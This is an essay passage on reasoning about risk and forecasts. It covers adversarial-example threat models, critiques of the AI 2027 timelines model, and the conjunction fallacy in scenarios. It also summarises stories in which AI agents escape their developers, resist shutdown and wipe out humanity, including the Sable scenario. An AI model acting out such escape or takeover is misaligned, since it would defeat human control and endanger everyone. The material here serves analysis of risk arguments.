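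AI developers who write safety cases for their own systems are in much the same position as BAE. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls constructing a safety case "an example of motivated reasoning", because a developer may be trying to demonstrate safety as best it can rather than find out impartially whether the system is safe. It is fine for a developer to make the best case for its product, as long as someone else has the job of challenging that case and reads it first.

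### Attackers who make only tiny changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For years, much of the research used one particular version of the problem. The attacker starts with a given picture and may change it only so slightly that a person would notice no difference. A common way of writing the limit is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

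where x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and ε is a small number, such as 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A defence then earns a score, which is the share of test pictures that the model still gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes.

This rule of the game becomes an assumption about the world when someone claims that a better score makes a real product more secure, because that claim depends on real attackers following the rule. Many have no reason to. A spammer, for example, wants a picture that gets through the filter and still sells something. It doesn't have to look like an original, because nobody will compare it with one.

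Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the people trying to get past a filter keep to tiny changes, and that the filter stops half of them and a fifth of everyone else. Overall, it stops 21.5%. Raising its success rate against tiny changes from 50% to 90% would be a strong research result, but the overall rate would rise by only two points, to 23.5%. If every attacker kept to tiny changes, the overall rate would rise by 40 points. Nobody can tell how much a better score would help in practice without estimating what share of attackers keep to tiny changes.

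The assumption is convenient because it makes the problem measurable. Two laboratories can compare their defences using a standard set of pictures and the same value of ε, without knowing anything about any attacker. A more realistic rule would allow any picture that serves the attacker's purpose, but that rule has no formula, needs people to judge the results, and changes from one product to the next.

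That is also a good defence of the assumption, because a research field needs tests that other people can repeat. If a change too small to see can alter a model's answer, the model doesn't recognise things the way people do, which is worth knowing even if nobody ever attacks it. The behaviour of real attackers is a crux for someone who wants to protect a spam filter, but not for someone studying how models recognise things. A paper that opens with the spam filter and then tests only tiny changes has moved from one purpose to the other without an argument.

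Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked researchers to supply that argument. They classify the possible rules for attackers and defenders, and argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. They don't object to work on hypothetical future threats, but they want a bias towards real ones. They admit that they don't know every relevant fact about the systems in their own examples, and regard an honest attempt at such an example, even a rough outline, as the bare minimum.

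The requirement is easy to meet, because a determined researcher can think up one story to fit nearly any set of rules. A single example also doesn't show how common the situation is, which the 5% in the calculation above measures. The requirement does catch work whose authors never thought about an attacker at all.

### Attackers who calculate gradients

A related assumption concerns what the attacker knows. Many studies let the attacker calculate the model's gradients, which show how a slight change in each part of the input would change the output. Calculating them directly requires access to the inside of the model. In 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they had been unable to identify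 one who did. That paper also criticizes two earlier reviews for not considering that modern models keep changing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) makes the same criticism of attacks on software that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. It calls gradient-based attacks a powerful research tool but not a particularly practical one in that setting. A real attacker can't see the gradients of a model that a company has installed, and the company doesn't design the model for outsiders to query. The measurements that describe network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change one freely the way a researcher can change a pixel in an image.

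The question remains open for defenders. Failing to find an attacker who uses gradients is weaker evidence than finding that attackers don't use them, because successful evasions may go unnoticed and victims who notice may keep quiet. Attackers who now succeed by simpler means don't need gradients, but they might if those means stopped working.

The sceptical view can be convenient too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* proposes a defence that takes fewer resources than the usual ones, and argues that the impracticality of gradient-based attacks makes this proposal "even more compelling". It gives good reasons, which readers can check. But assuming a weak attacker is convenient for a paper proposing such a defence, much as assuming a measurable one was for the older papers.

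### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future of AI, published in 2025 by the AI Futures team along with a model to support its dates. The model projects the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The disputed assumption is that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to a critique of the model, describes this "superexponential" curve as underpinning the whole forecast.

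Under exponential growth, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long. A simple way to make growth faster is to let each doubling take a fixed fraction r of the time that the last one took. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T + rT + r²T + … + rⁿ⁻¹T = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

However large n gets, this total never reaches T / (1 − r). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by a fixed date.

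Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems can now do one-hour tasks and that the next doubling in task length will take six months. Reaching tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would require 11 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | Time until AI does year-long tasks | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 5.5 years | Never |
| 5% less time than the last | 4.3 years | 10 years |
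| 10% less | 3.4 years | 5 years |
| 20% less | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

The shape of the growth curve can matter more than the data that go into it. Suppose today's systems can really do only 3.5-second tasks, a thousandth of the measured length. Reaching year-long tasks would then take ten more doublings than expected. With exponential growth, that delays them by five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only one year.

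A forecaster can hedge by giving each curve a probability. If the only choices are the exponential curve and the one with 10% shorter doublings, the chance of year-long tasks within four years equals the probability given to the second curve, so someone who gives it 50% will forecast a 50% chance. In a real model other inputs are uncertain too, so the two numbers won't match exactly, but the forecast's dependence on the curve helps explain why critics focused on it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes trying out the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, because that growth looked suspicious.

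An early date doesn't strictly need the assumption. If every doubling took four months, with no acceleration, AI systems would reach year-long tasks in 3.7 years. There is also a reasonable argument for some acceleration. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require less new skill than the early ones. And if AI systems ever match people on tasks of every length, their time horizon must become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. But none of this shows that the acceleration has already started, or that each doubling will be 10% shorter rather than 2%.

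### The critique and the reply

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the model at length in June. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, and had little trouble with the simulation, which runs to only about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique is about the superexponential curve, for which titotal found no adequate justification. The general standard behind it is that a model should have strong conceptual reasons in its favour, or a record of matching existing data, before anyone makes decisions with it.

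Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, checked the article for errors before it came out. He also released an updated model on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. titotal thought the update dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood.

The model's makers conceded that it was imperfect, partly for lack of time, but called it the "least bad" timelines model. They had published it to show where their estimates came from and to let others criticise it or build on it. They also asked what titotal would use instead, since people have to make decisions somehow. One answer from the discussion was that a formal model can be worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and his readers would have done better without the prediction.

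*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. Two curves can fit the same history almost equally well and give very different forecasts, so past data may not show which is right. In the example above, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI systems would be doing 32-hour tasks after about two years. With exponential growth they would be doing 17-hour tasks, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. But after three and a half years, the figures are about 2,000 hours and about 120.

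This helps titotal's case more than it hurts it. If the data fit the curves about equally well, a good fit is no reason to believe in the faster one, and the forecast should show how much its dates depend on which curve is used. A forecaster who had read a draft of the critique singled out a related fault, that the model gave no range for some of the inputs that most affected its result. The same forecaster gave little weight to the complaint that the makers had guessed some of their numbers, since forecasters can hardly avoid guessing. Setting the probability of acceleration to zero is also a strong assumption, though, and "it looked suspicious" is not much evidence for it.

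The makers said that they had wanted to justify the timelines in *AI 2027* and had limited time to do it, which leaves open whether the assumption was convenient. They may have started with the dates and chosen the curve to produce them, or they may already have had reasons for the dates and written those reasons down as code. Neither explanation is evidence about whether time horizons will accelerate. The makers published the code and, by titotal's own account, were open to criticism and helpful in correspondence, which counts against any suggestion of concealment.

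### An inquiry, a self-criticism and an open dispute

The evidence that the assumption was convenient is much stronger for Nimrod than for the other two cases. Haddon-Cave had two years, official help and access to the people and documents involved, so he could trace the belief to specific hazards that specific people had left open. The critics of adversarial-example research had only the published papers and practitioners' accounts. They could show that the assumed attacker seldom resembled a real one, but not why any given researcher had chosen it. Researchers could also legitimately keep using the same test for other purposes.

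Nobody can yet make even that kind of finding about the AI 2027 curve, because it is a claim about the future and its critics have shown that it is poorly supported but not that it is false. It is best called disputed. It is a crux for anyone deciding how soon to prepare, and both sides can say, with little effort, what they would expect to see if they were right. An outsider working in their spare time found the weak point in 300 lines of published code within months, whereas most of the people who flew in XV230 had never heard of the document meant to protect them.

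## Separating the argument from the story in a scenario

The hospital's analysts could show the directors their four-step table or tell them a story. On a Friday night in March, a criminal group called Black Heron buys a former employee's password for $400. By midnight its AI agents are inside the network. On Saturday they use an ordinary administrator's account to open the backups and delete them, and nine days later the operating theatres are still closed.

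The story is easier to follow than the table, but it mixes narrative devices with details the conclusion depends on. The analysts could change the group's name without affecting their conclusion, but they could not so easily change the part about the backups. A reader who can't tell the two kinds of detail apart may believe the story too readily or reject its conclusion for an irrelevant reason.

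### Why analysts tell stories

A story forces its author to fill in details that an argument can leave out. An author who writes "We would restore from the backups" in an argument can stop there, but in a story has to decide who starts work on Sunday morning and which system they rebuild first. *AI 2027*, the scenario whose timelines model titotal criticized, gives a similar reason for its form. It calls claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, though this means depicting only one of many possible futures.

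Concrete claims also make mistakes easier to spot. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviewed the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects people to mock the team for whatever it gets wrong, and takes the team's willingness to risk this as a sign that it believes what it wrote. This is decent evidence that the team is sincere, but it doesn't show that the scenario is accurate.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they warn that relying mainly on scenarios to estimate a probability can be highly misleading, because a good story seems more likely than it is.

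### The conjunction fallacy

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. Any year in which Black Heron halts the hospital's care is also a year in which some group does, so the first can't be more likely than the second. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" more probable than B alone. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

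The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated it less likely than the second. Training in statistics helped in one version, where people rated each statement on a nine-point scale. In that version, 82% of undergraduates committed the fallacy, against 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Expertise in the subject didn't protect doctors from the error. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they tended to rank partial paralysis together with breathlessness, a typical symptom, as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, they made the error 91% of the time on average.

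In the experiments closest to threat modelling, people made forecasts. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of events in 1983. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, did the same. Some saw only an outcome, and others saw the outcome together with a possible cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with it |
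|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, a type of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers. The students made the estimates in the first row. In the second row, the professionals more than tripled their estimate.

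Much of a story's persuasiveness seems to come from the link between cause and effect. In another experiment, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of the effect given the cause and adjust too little. In the hospital's story, the chance of a long recovery once Black Heron has reached the backups is 0.6, ten times the chance of the whole path.

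Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters can't have read the short version as "suspension without an invasion", since each person saw only one version. But the long version may have given them new information. Someone who had never thought of Poland would be right to raise their estimate on learning of a plausible route to a break in relations, and the other group's mistake would then be failing to imagine that route. This can't explain the Linda result, where the same people compared both statements.

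An analyst can check which has happened by asking readers of a story how likely the story is and how likely its outcome is by any route. If both estimates have risen and the outcome is still rated at least as likely as the story, the readers may have learned of a route they had missed. If they rate the story as more likely than the outcome, they have committed the fallacy. Asking for counts instead of percentages, as the hospital did when it imagined a thousand years like the coming one, makes the fallacy much less common.

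Stories can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman note that when people think in scenarios, an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A recovery plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to work, makes a reassuring story, but the whole plan has only a 48% chance of working. Its failure is hard to narrate because any of the seven steps could go wrong.

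### Unpacking an outcome into scenarios

Unpacking an outcome means dividing it into specific ways it could happen. Businesses hire scenario consultants to do this as a cure for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock tried it on political experts, asking them to imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes the results, which come from Tetlock's book on expert political judgement. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, which is the loss of accuracy that Artner and colleagues mentioned.

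The people most affected were subject specialists whom Tetlock calls foxes, open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, but in this exercise hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed odd possibilities. Specialists can presumably invent more convincing details than anyone else, which is worrying for a field where they write most of the scenarios.

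Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar effect when experts on world politics considered how history could have gone differently. The more effort they put into exploring alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. But refusing to imagine alternatives can also distort judgment, since experts with strong theories tended to dismiss the idea that events they had already explained could easily have turned out otherwise.

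Sometimes the total should rise after unpacking. The hospital's estimate correctly rose from 6% to 10.7% when its analysts remembered the records supplier. Analysts can tell a discovery from inflation by listing every outcome, including the dull ones, and making the probabilities add up to 100%. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that taught this rule in its training on scenarios, which took less than an hour a year.

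In the hospital's original table, the complete list is:

- no group targets the hospital: 50%
- a group targets it but doesn't get in: 30%
- a group gets in but doesn't reach the backups: 10%
- a group reaches the backups, but recovery takes a week or less: 4%
- recovery takes over a week: 6%

A director who hears about Black Heron and wants to raise the last figure to 15% has to take nine points from the other four. The director must then say which step has become more likely to succeed, and give a reason other than the scenario now being easier to picture.

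### Deleting and replacing details

To find out what a story's conclusion depends on, an analyst can put each detail through four steps:

1. Delete the detail. If the conclusion still follows, the detail is a narrative device.
2. If deleting it leaves a gap, replace it with a different detail of the same kind.
3. Ask whether the conclusion survives the replacement, and try several more.
4. Ask what all the successful replacements have in common. A premise that every one of them needs is the candidate crux.

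| Detail in the story | Replacement | Does the conclusion survive? | What every working version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group is called Black Heron | Any other name, or none | Yes | Nothing further |
| It buys a former employee's password | It tricks a nurse into giving one away | Yes | Some way into the network |
| It deletes the backups | It encrypts them, or spoils them slowly for months | Yes | An intruder can reach the backups |
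| An ordinary administrator's account opens the backups | Only a separate password does, and the group can't get it | No | An intruder can reach the backups |

The fourth step matters most in the third row. Deleting the backups is a replaceable detail, but each replacement also depends on the intruder being able to reach the backups. An analyst who stopped at step 3 would have called the whole sentence illustrative and missed that assumption. The manager and the tester disagree about it, so it is a real crux.

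The result depends on the range of replacements the analyst tries. Care also stops for over a week if no one reaches the backups but they were never able to restore all of the hospital's systems. This is a different story and needs its own test, but both it and the story in which someone reaches the backups depend on the premise that the hospital can't restore its systems within a week.

A conclusion may still depend on a detail even if one replacement works. Suppose the staff would catch an intruder on any day except the weekend. The conclusion still holds if the scenario moves from Saturday to Sunday, but not if it moves to Tuesday. A real group would choose the weekend, so the restriction hardly reduces its chance of success. An accident that was equally likely on any day would fall on a weekend only two times in seven, so a similar restriction would make a story about an accident much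 less likely. The analyst should therefore ask what share of the replacements work, as well as whether any do.

Harmless details still make the story itself very improbable. If Black Heron carries out one in 20 such attacks, and attacks are equally likely on any day of the week and in any month, the chance of a long halt that begins with Black Heron on a Friday in March is

0.06 × 1/20 × 1/7 × 1/12 = 0.000036,

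or one in 28,000. The chance of a long halt is still 6%, because it is the sum over every group, day and month. Someone who replies that the story will almost certainly not happen is right about the story and has said nothing about the 6%.

### The scenario text of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. China steals some of the company's technology, and the two countries race. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

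The team calls the story its best guess, and when Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027* to an online forum, he described the team as highly uncertain and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". One of his co-authors explained the date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members expected slower progress, so the co-author suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

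The most likely year in a forecast can easily come before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 45% to later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the running total first passes 50% in 2028. "Our best guess is 2027" and "it will probably happen after 2027" are then both true.

The name OpenBrain could be changed without affecting the argument. If the conclusion is that competition pushes developers to take risks, the theft by China could be replaced too, because an American rival a few months behind would support that conclusion equally well. Both versions include a developer that believes it can't risk slowing down, so that belief is a candidate crux.

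Whether the date can be changed depends on the conclusion a reader draws. Moving the story to 2035 doesn't weaken the case that AI could escape human control, but it does undermine the case that governments must act within two years. Almost every version of the story that supports the second conclusion has to assume that AI progress keeps accelerating, which is the assumption critics mainly attack. It is fair to reply that the scenario never presented 2027 as certain, but this also means that it supports the urgent conclusion much less strongly than a quick reading suggests.

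The scenario's writers ran a replacement test themselves by writing two endings. They changed one decision, whether to slow down, and the outcome changed with it, so they clearly think that decision matters. This shows what they believe, but it isn't evidence that slowing down would work, because they chose both outcomes.

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince readers of its authors' view of the world. Readers who treat it as a forecast should check its dates and figures against events and count any errors against the forecasters. Those who treat it as an argument should look for the premises that remain when the dates and figures are removed.

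### The story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI far more capable than people, if built with anything like present methods, will kill everyone. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story about an AI named Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, gathers money and helpers, and destroys humanity.

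Yudkowsky and Soares present this scenario as one of many possible routes and don't claim to know which one a real AI would take. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger player. You can predict that you will lose but not which moves your opponent will make, because if you could predict those, you would play just as well. Yudkowsky knew how stories affect judgement, having warned readers years earlier in *Conjunction Fallacy* to count the details in a futurist's predictions.

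Most of Sable's methods pass the replacement test. If one weapon wouldn't work, the story could use another, and if Sable couldn't escape over the internet, somebody could steal it. Every version depends on the premise that an AI so much more capable than people would find some way to defeat them. That premise is a crux, because many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study doubted that AI could kill everyone. The chess comparison doesn't settle whether the premise is true, because a strong player who reliably beats a weak one from an equal start may lose after giving up a queen and both rooks, and people begin with control of the power stations and factories.

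Critics say that every version also needs a sudden jump in capability. Sable is far ahead of earlier systems, and its makers don't notice in time. They argue that if AI improved slowly, developers would see weaker systems misbehave in small ways and learn to correct them, and no single system would be far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the argument doesn't depend on the jump. However slowly AI improves, there must be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do so, and if the methods then fail on one that is strong enough, nobody gets a second attempt.

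This is a good answer to the claim that the argument depends on speed, but it replaces the jump with another premise, that the lessons from weaker systems are a poor guide to the first dangerous one. A sudden jump would be an obvious reason to expect that, since the last system tested would be very different from the next. If progress is slow, each system differs only a little from the one before, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to give some other reason, such as that a system may behave differently once it is able to win. Critics have to show that the lessons would carry over, which slow progress alone doesn't guarantee. The candidate crux is therefore whether methods that work on AI systems too weak to take over will keep working on systems that are strong enough.

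### Refuting a detail and retreating from one

Critics often refute a replaceable detail and think they have refuted the argument. The hospital's manager might search the criminal marketplaces, find no password for sale, and declare the Black Heron story impossible. The tester could answer that the group would trick a nurse instead. To refute the argument, the manager has to challenge an assumption that both versions depend on, such as that the group can reach the backup.

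Attacking a detail is fair when the author offered it as proof that something can be done. If the tester's only evidence that intruders can reach the backups is one worked example, and that example fails, the claim is unsupported, even if other examples might exist. The tester should supply another, in enough detail for somebody to check.

Authors make the opposite mistake when they use a detail to persuade people, then call it illustrative once somebody challenges it. People defend the models Pfleiderer calls chameleons in much the same way. An author can avoid the suspicion by saying at the start which details are illustrative. When it introduced the scenario, the *AI 2027* team did this for the date, and Yudkowsky and Soares did it for Sable's route. Neither was changing its position on those points in response to criticism, though a reader may still come away more confident in the date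 or the route than the authors intended.

An author who honestly replies "that was only an example" should usually still lower the estimate. Suppose the tester can think of four ways into the hospital's network, and each accounts for a quarter of the 0.4 in step B. The manager shows that two of them are closed. If the groups that would have used those two give up, step B falls to 0.2 and the chance of a long halt falls from 6% to 3%. If they all switch to the other two ways and do just as well, it stays at 6%. A tester who still says 6% is assuming the second case, but the right figure is probably somewhere between the two.

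## Turning a crux into a question and reading the answer

The manager and the tester agree that the second recovery site is worth buying only if an intruder could easily reach the backups. They could still argue about this for years, because "reach" is vague and nobody has set a date for finding out. They need a question that a stranger could settle, and a written record of how each answer would change their estimates. Researchers have written many such questions about AI risk since 2022, and the first of them now have answers.

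### Writing a question that a stranger could settle

The hospital's question could look like this:

| Part | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Event | A technician with only an ordinary administrator's account deletes or overwrites a test copy in the backups |
| Date | By 5 p.m. on 31 January |
| Judge | A security engineer with no stake in the purchase, who reads the system's log |
| Borderline case | If the technician can read the copy but not change it, that is a third answer |
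| If nobody runs the test | The question has no answer, and the estimate stays at 6% |

The list the manager drew up beforehand gives the chance of a long halt as 10.8% for a failure, 0.6% for a pass and 3.6% for the third answer. The analysts put the chance of a failure at 53% and think the third answer is too unlikely to affect that figure.

A failure would be more conclusive than a pass. If the technician deletes the copy, the analysts will know that ordinary accounts can delete copies. But if the technician can't do it in a day, a criminal group with three months might still find a way. The analysts should therefore give the technician every advantage an intruder could plausibly gain, such as a list of the backup system's settings. If they don't, they shouldn't lower their estimate all the way to 0.6% after a pass.

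Whether anyone accepts the answer can depend on who judges it. One question in the 2023 collaboration between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. The concerned side would choose the panel that settled it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a "yes" would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. For a question about US regulation, they planned to have a panel of forecasters resolve any ambiguity, with each side recommending half the panel.

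Question writers also need to decide borderline cases in advance, because otherwise two people could give the same forecast while imagining different events. Another question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. While people were still forecasting, the organisers explained that AI drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't count, because similar violence could have happened without them. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count as damage either.

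### Setting signposts

An assumption can fail after a test has confirmed it. For example, the assumption about the separate password might fail when the hospital changes its backup supplier in the spring. The analysts can repeat the test on the day of the change, but they also need signposts, which are warning signs planners choose in advance. Each signpost needs a person to look for it and an action to take if it appears.

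Suppose the backups pass in January, and the analysts think there is a 10% chance that the new supplier's system will accept ordinary accounts. As a signpost, they choose a support call in which the supplier's engineer gets into the backups without anyone typing the separate password. They put the chance of noticing such a call within a month at 80% if the password requirement has lapsed, and the chance of a false alarm at 10% if it hasn't, because a technician may have typed the password earlier.

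If they notice such a call, the chance that the requirement has lapsed rises from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, and the chance of a long halt rises from 1.6% to 5.4%. That isn't enough to justify buying the site, since the analysts would have to be 92% sure that ordinary accounts can open the backups, but it is easily enough to justify repeating a one-day test. The action beside this signpost should therefore be "run the test again", and only the test's result should lead to a purchase.

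If a month passes without such a call, the 10% falls to about 2.4%, but only if somebody was listening to the calls. A signpost also has to appear early enough to be useful. If the site takes eight months to build, a signpost that appears a week before the attack is too late to guide the purchase, though there may still be time to correct the login settings.

### Do interviews produce better questions?

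The hospital's crux is fairly easy to turn into a question, but it is much harder to find a question about the next few years whose answer would change anyone's mind about AI and human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* tested one way to find such questions. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that starts from the distant outcome and works back through the nearer events that would make it more or less likely.

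McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person for events that would greatly change their estimate and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. They turned the answers into 75 questions. One began as the worry that AI systems might take control away from people without killing anyone. It became the question of whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several specific things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

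Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their view. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. The scores are averages, given as percentages of the maximum value of information (VOI).

| Questions from interviews | Score | Popular platform questions | Score |
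|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond badly | 6.34% | Success of a project to align superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away people's rights or assets | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
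| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those with answers due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

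The comparison is less impressive than "nine times" sounds. People who write questions for forecasting platforms usually choose events that matter in themselves and aren't trying to find out about extinction, so it is unsurprising that questions written for that purpose did better. Also, only eight superforecasters took part, and they scored how much they expected to learn, which nobody can check until the answers are known. The study does show that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is, and that the platforms had neglected some topics. Questions about concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the interview set but only 7% of the platform set.

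The method also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and perhaps using language models to help draft or filter them. They would reserve the full process for important subjects with large research budgets. A hospital can get most of the benefit in an afternoon by asking the manager, the tester and a few others what they could learn by June that would change their minds.

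### The novice biology trial

Some threat models of biological attack assume that novices fail mainly because they lack information, and that an AI model could supply it. If so, novices who use language models should do better in a laboratory than those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was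 in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results are some evidence of a modest benefit.

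### What the null result settles

The trial is strong evidence against the large effect that many people expected. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the language-model group to finish. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance that four or fewer of the group's 77 members would finish would have been about one in a million.

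The non-significant result is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had thought language models were equally likely to double the odds or to do nothing. The trial would find no significant difference 64% of the time if the models double the odds, and about 95% of the time if they do nothing. Learning only that the difference wasn't significant should therefore lower that person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

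The result doesn't show that novices already have all the information they need. Participants may have lacked practical skill that no text can supply, which would fit with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, so participants who relied on them may have failed because they still lacked correct information. Others may not have known what to ask. Better models would fix the wrong answers, and practice at asking questions would help people who didn't know what to ask, but neither would necessarily replace practical skill.

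Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials and let people attempt tasks separately. An attacker would have a harder job, because they would have to obtain everything and put the steps together. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, some training, or better software. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

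A null result like this can become outdated quickly. By October 2026 the trial was more than a year old. Most of its models were already available when it began, and participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before it ended. A finding that language models helped a lot would probably have stayed valid longer, since later models are usually better. The finding that they helped little depends on assuming that newer models, tools and users are no better than those in the trial. That assumption is convenient for a developer that wants to release a model, and the trial provides no support for it.

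It would help to decide at the start when to stop relying on the result, for example after a year or as soon as a new model corrects the kind of error that held participants back. After learning the outcome, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of the language-model group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the result will go out of date slowly. But forecasts about AI and biology have recently been too high in some cases and too low in others.

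### A forecast that came true years early

Forecasters expected too much of language models in the laboratory but too little on a written test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of such an epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3% for 2028. That estimate would rise to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

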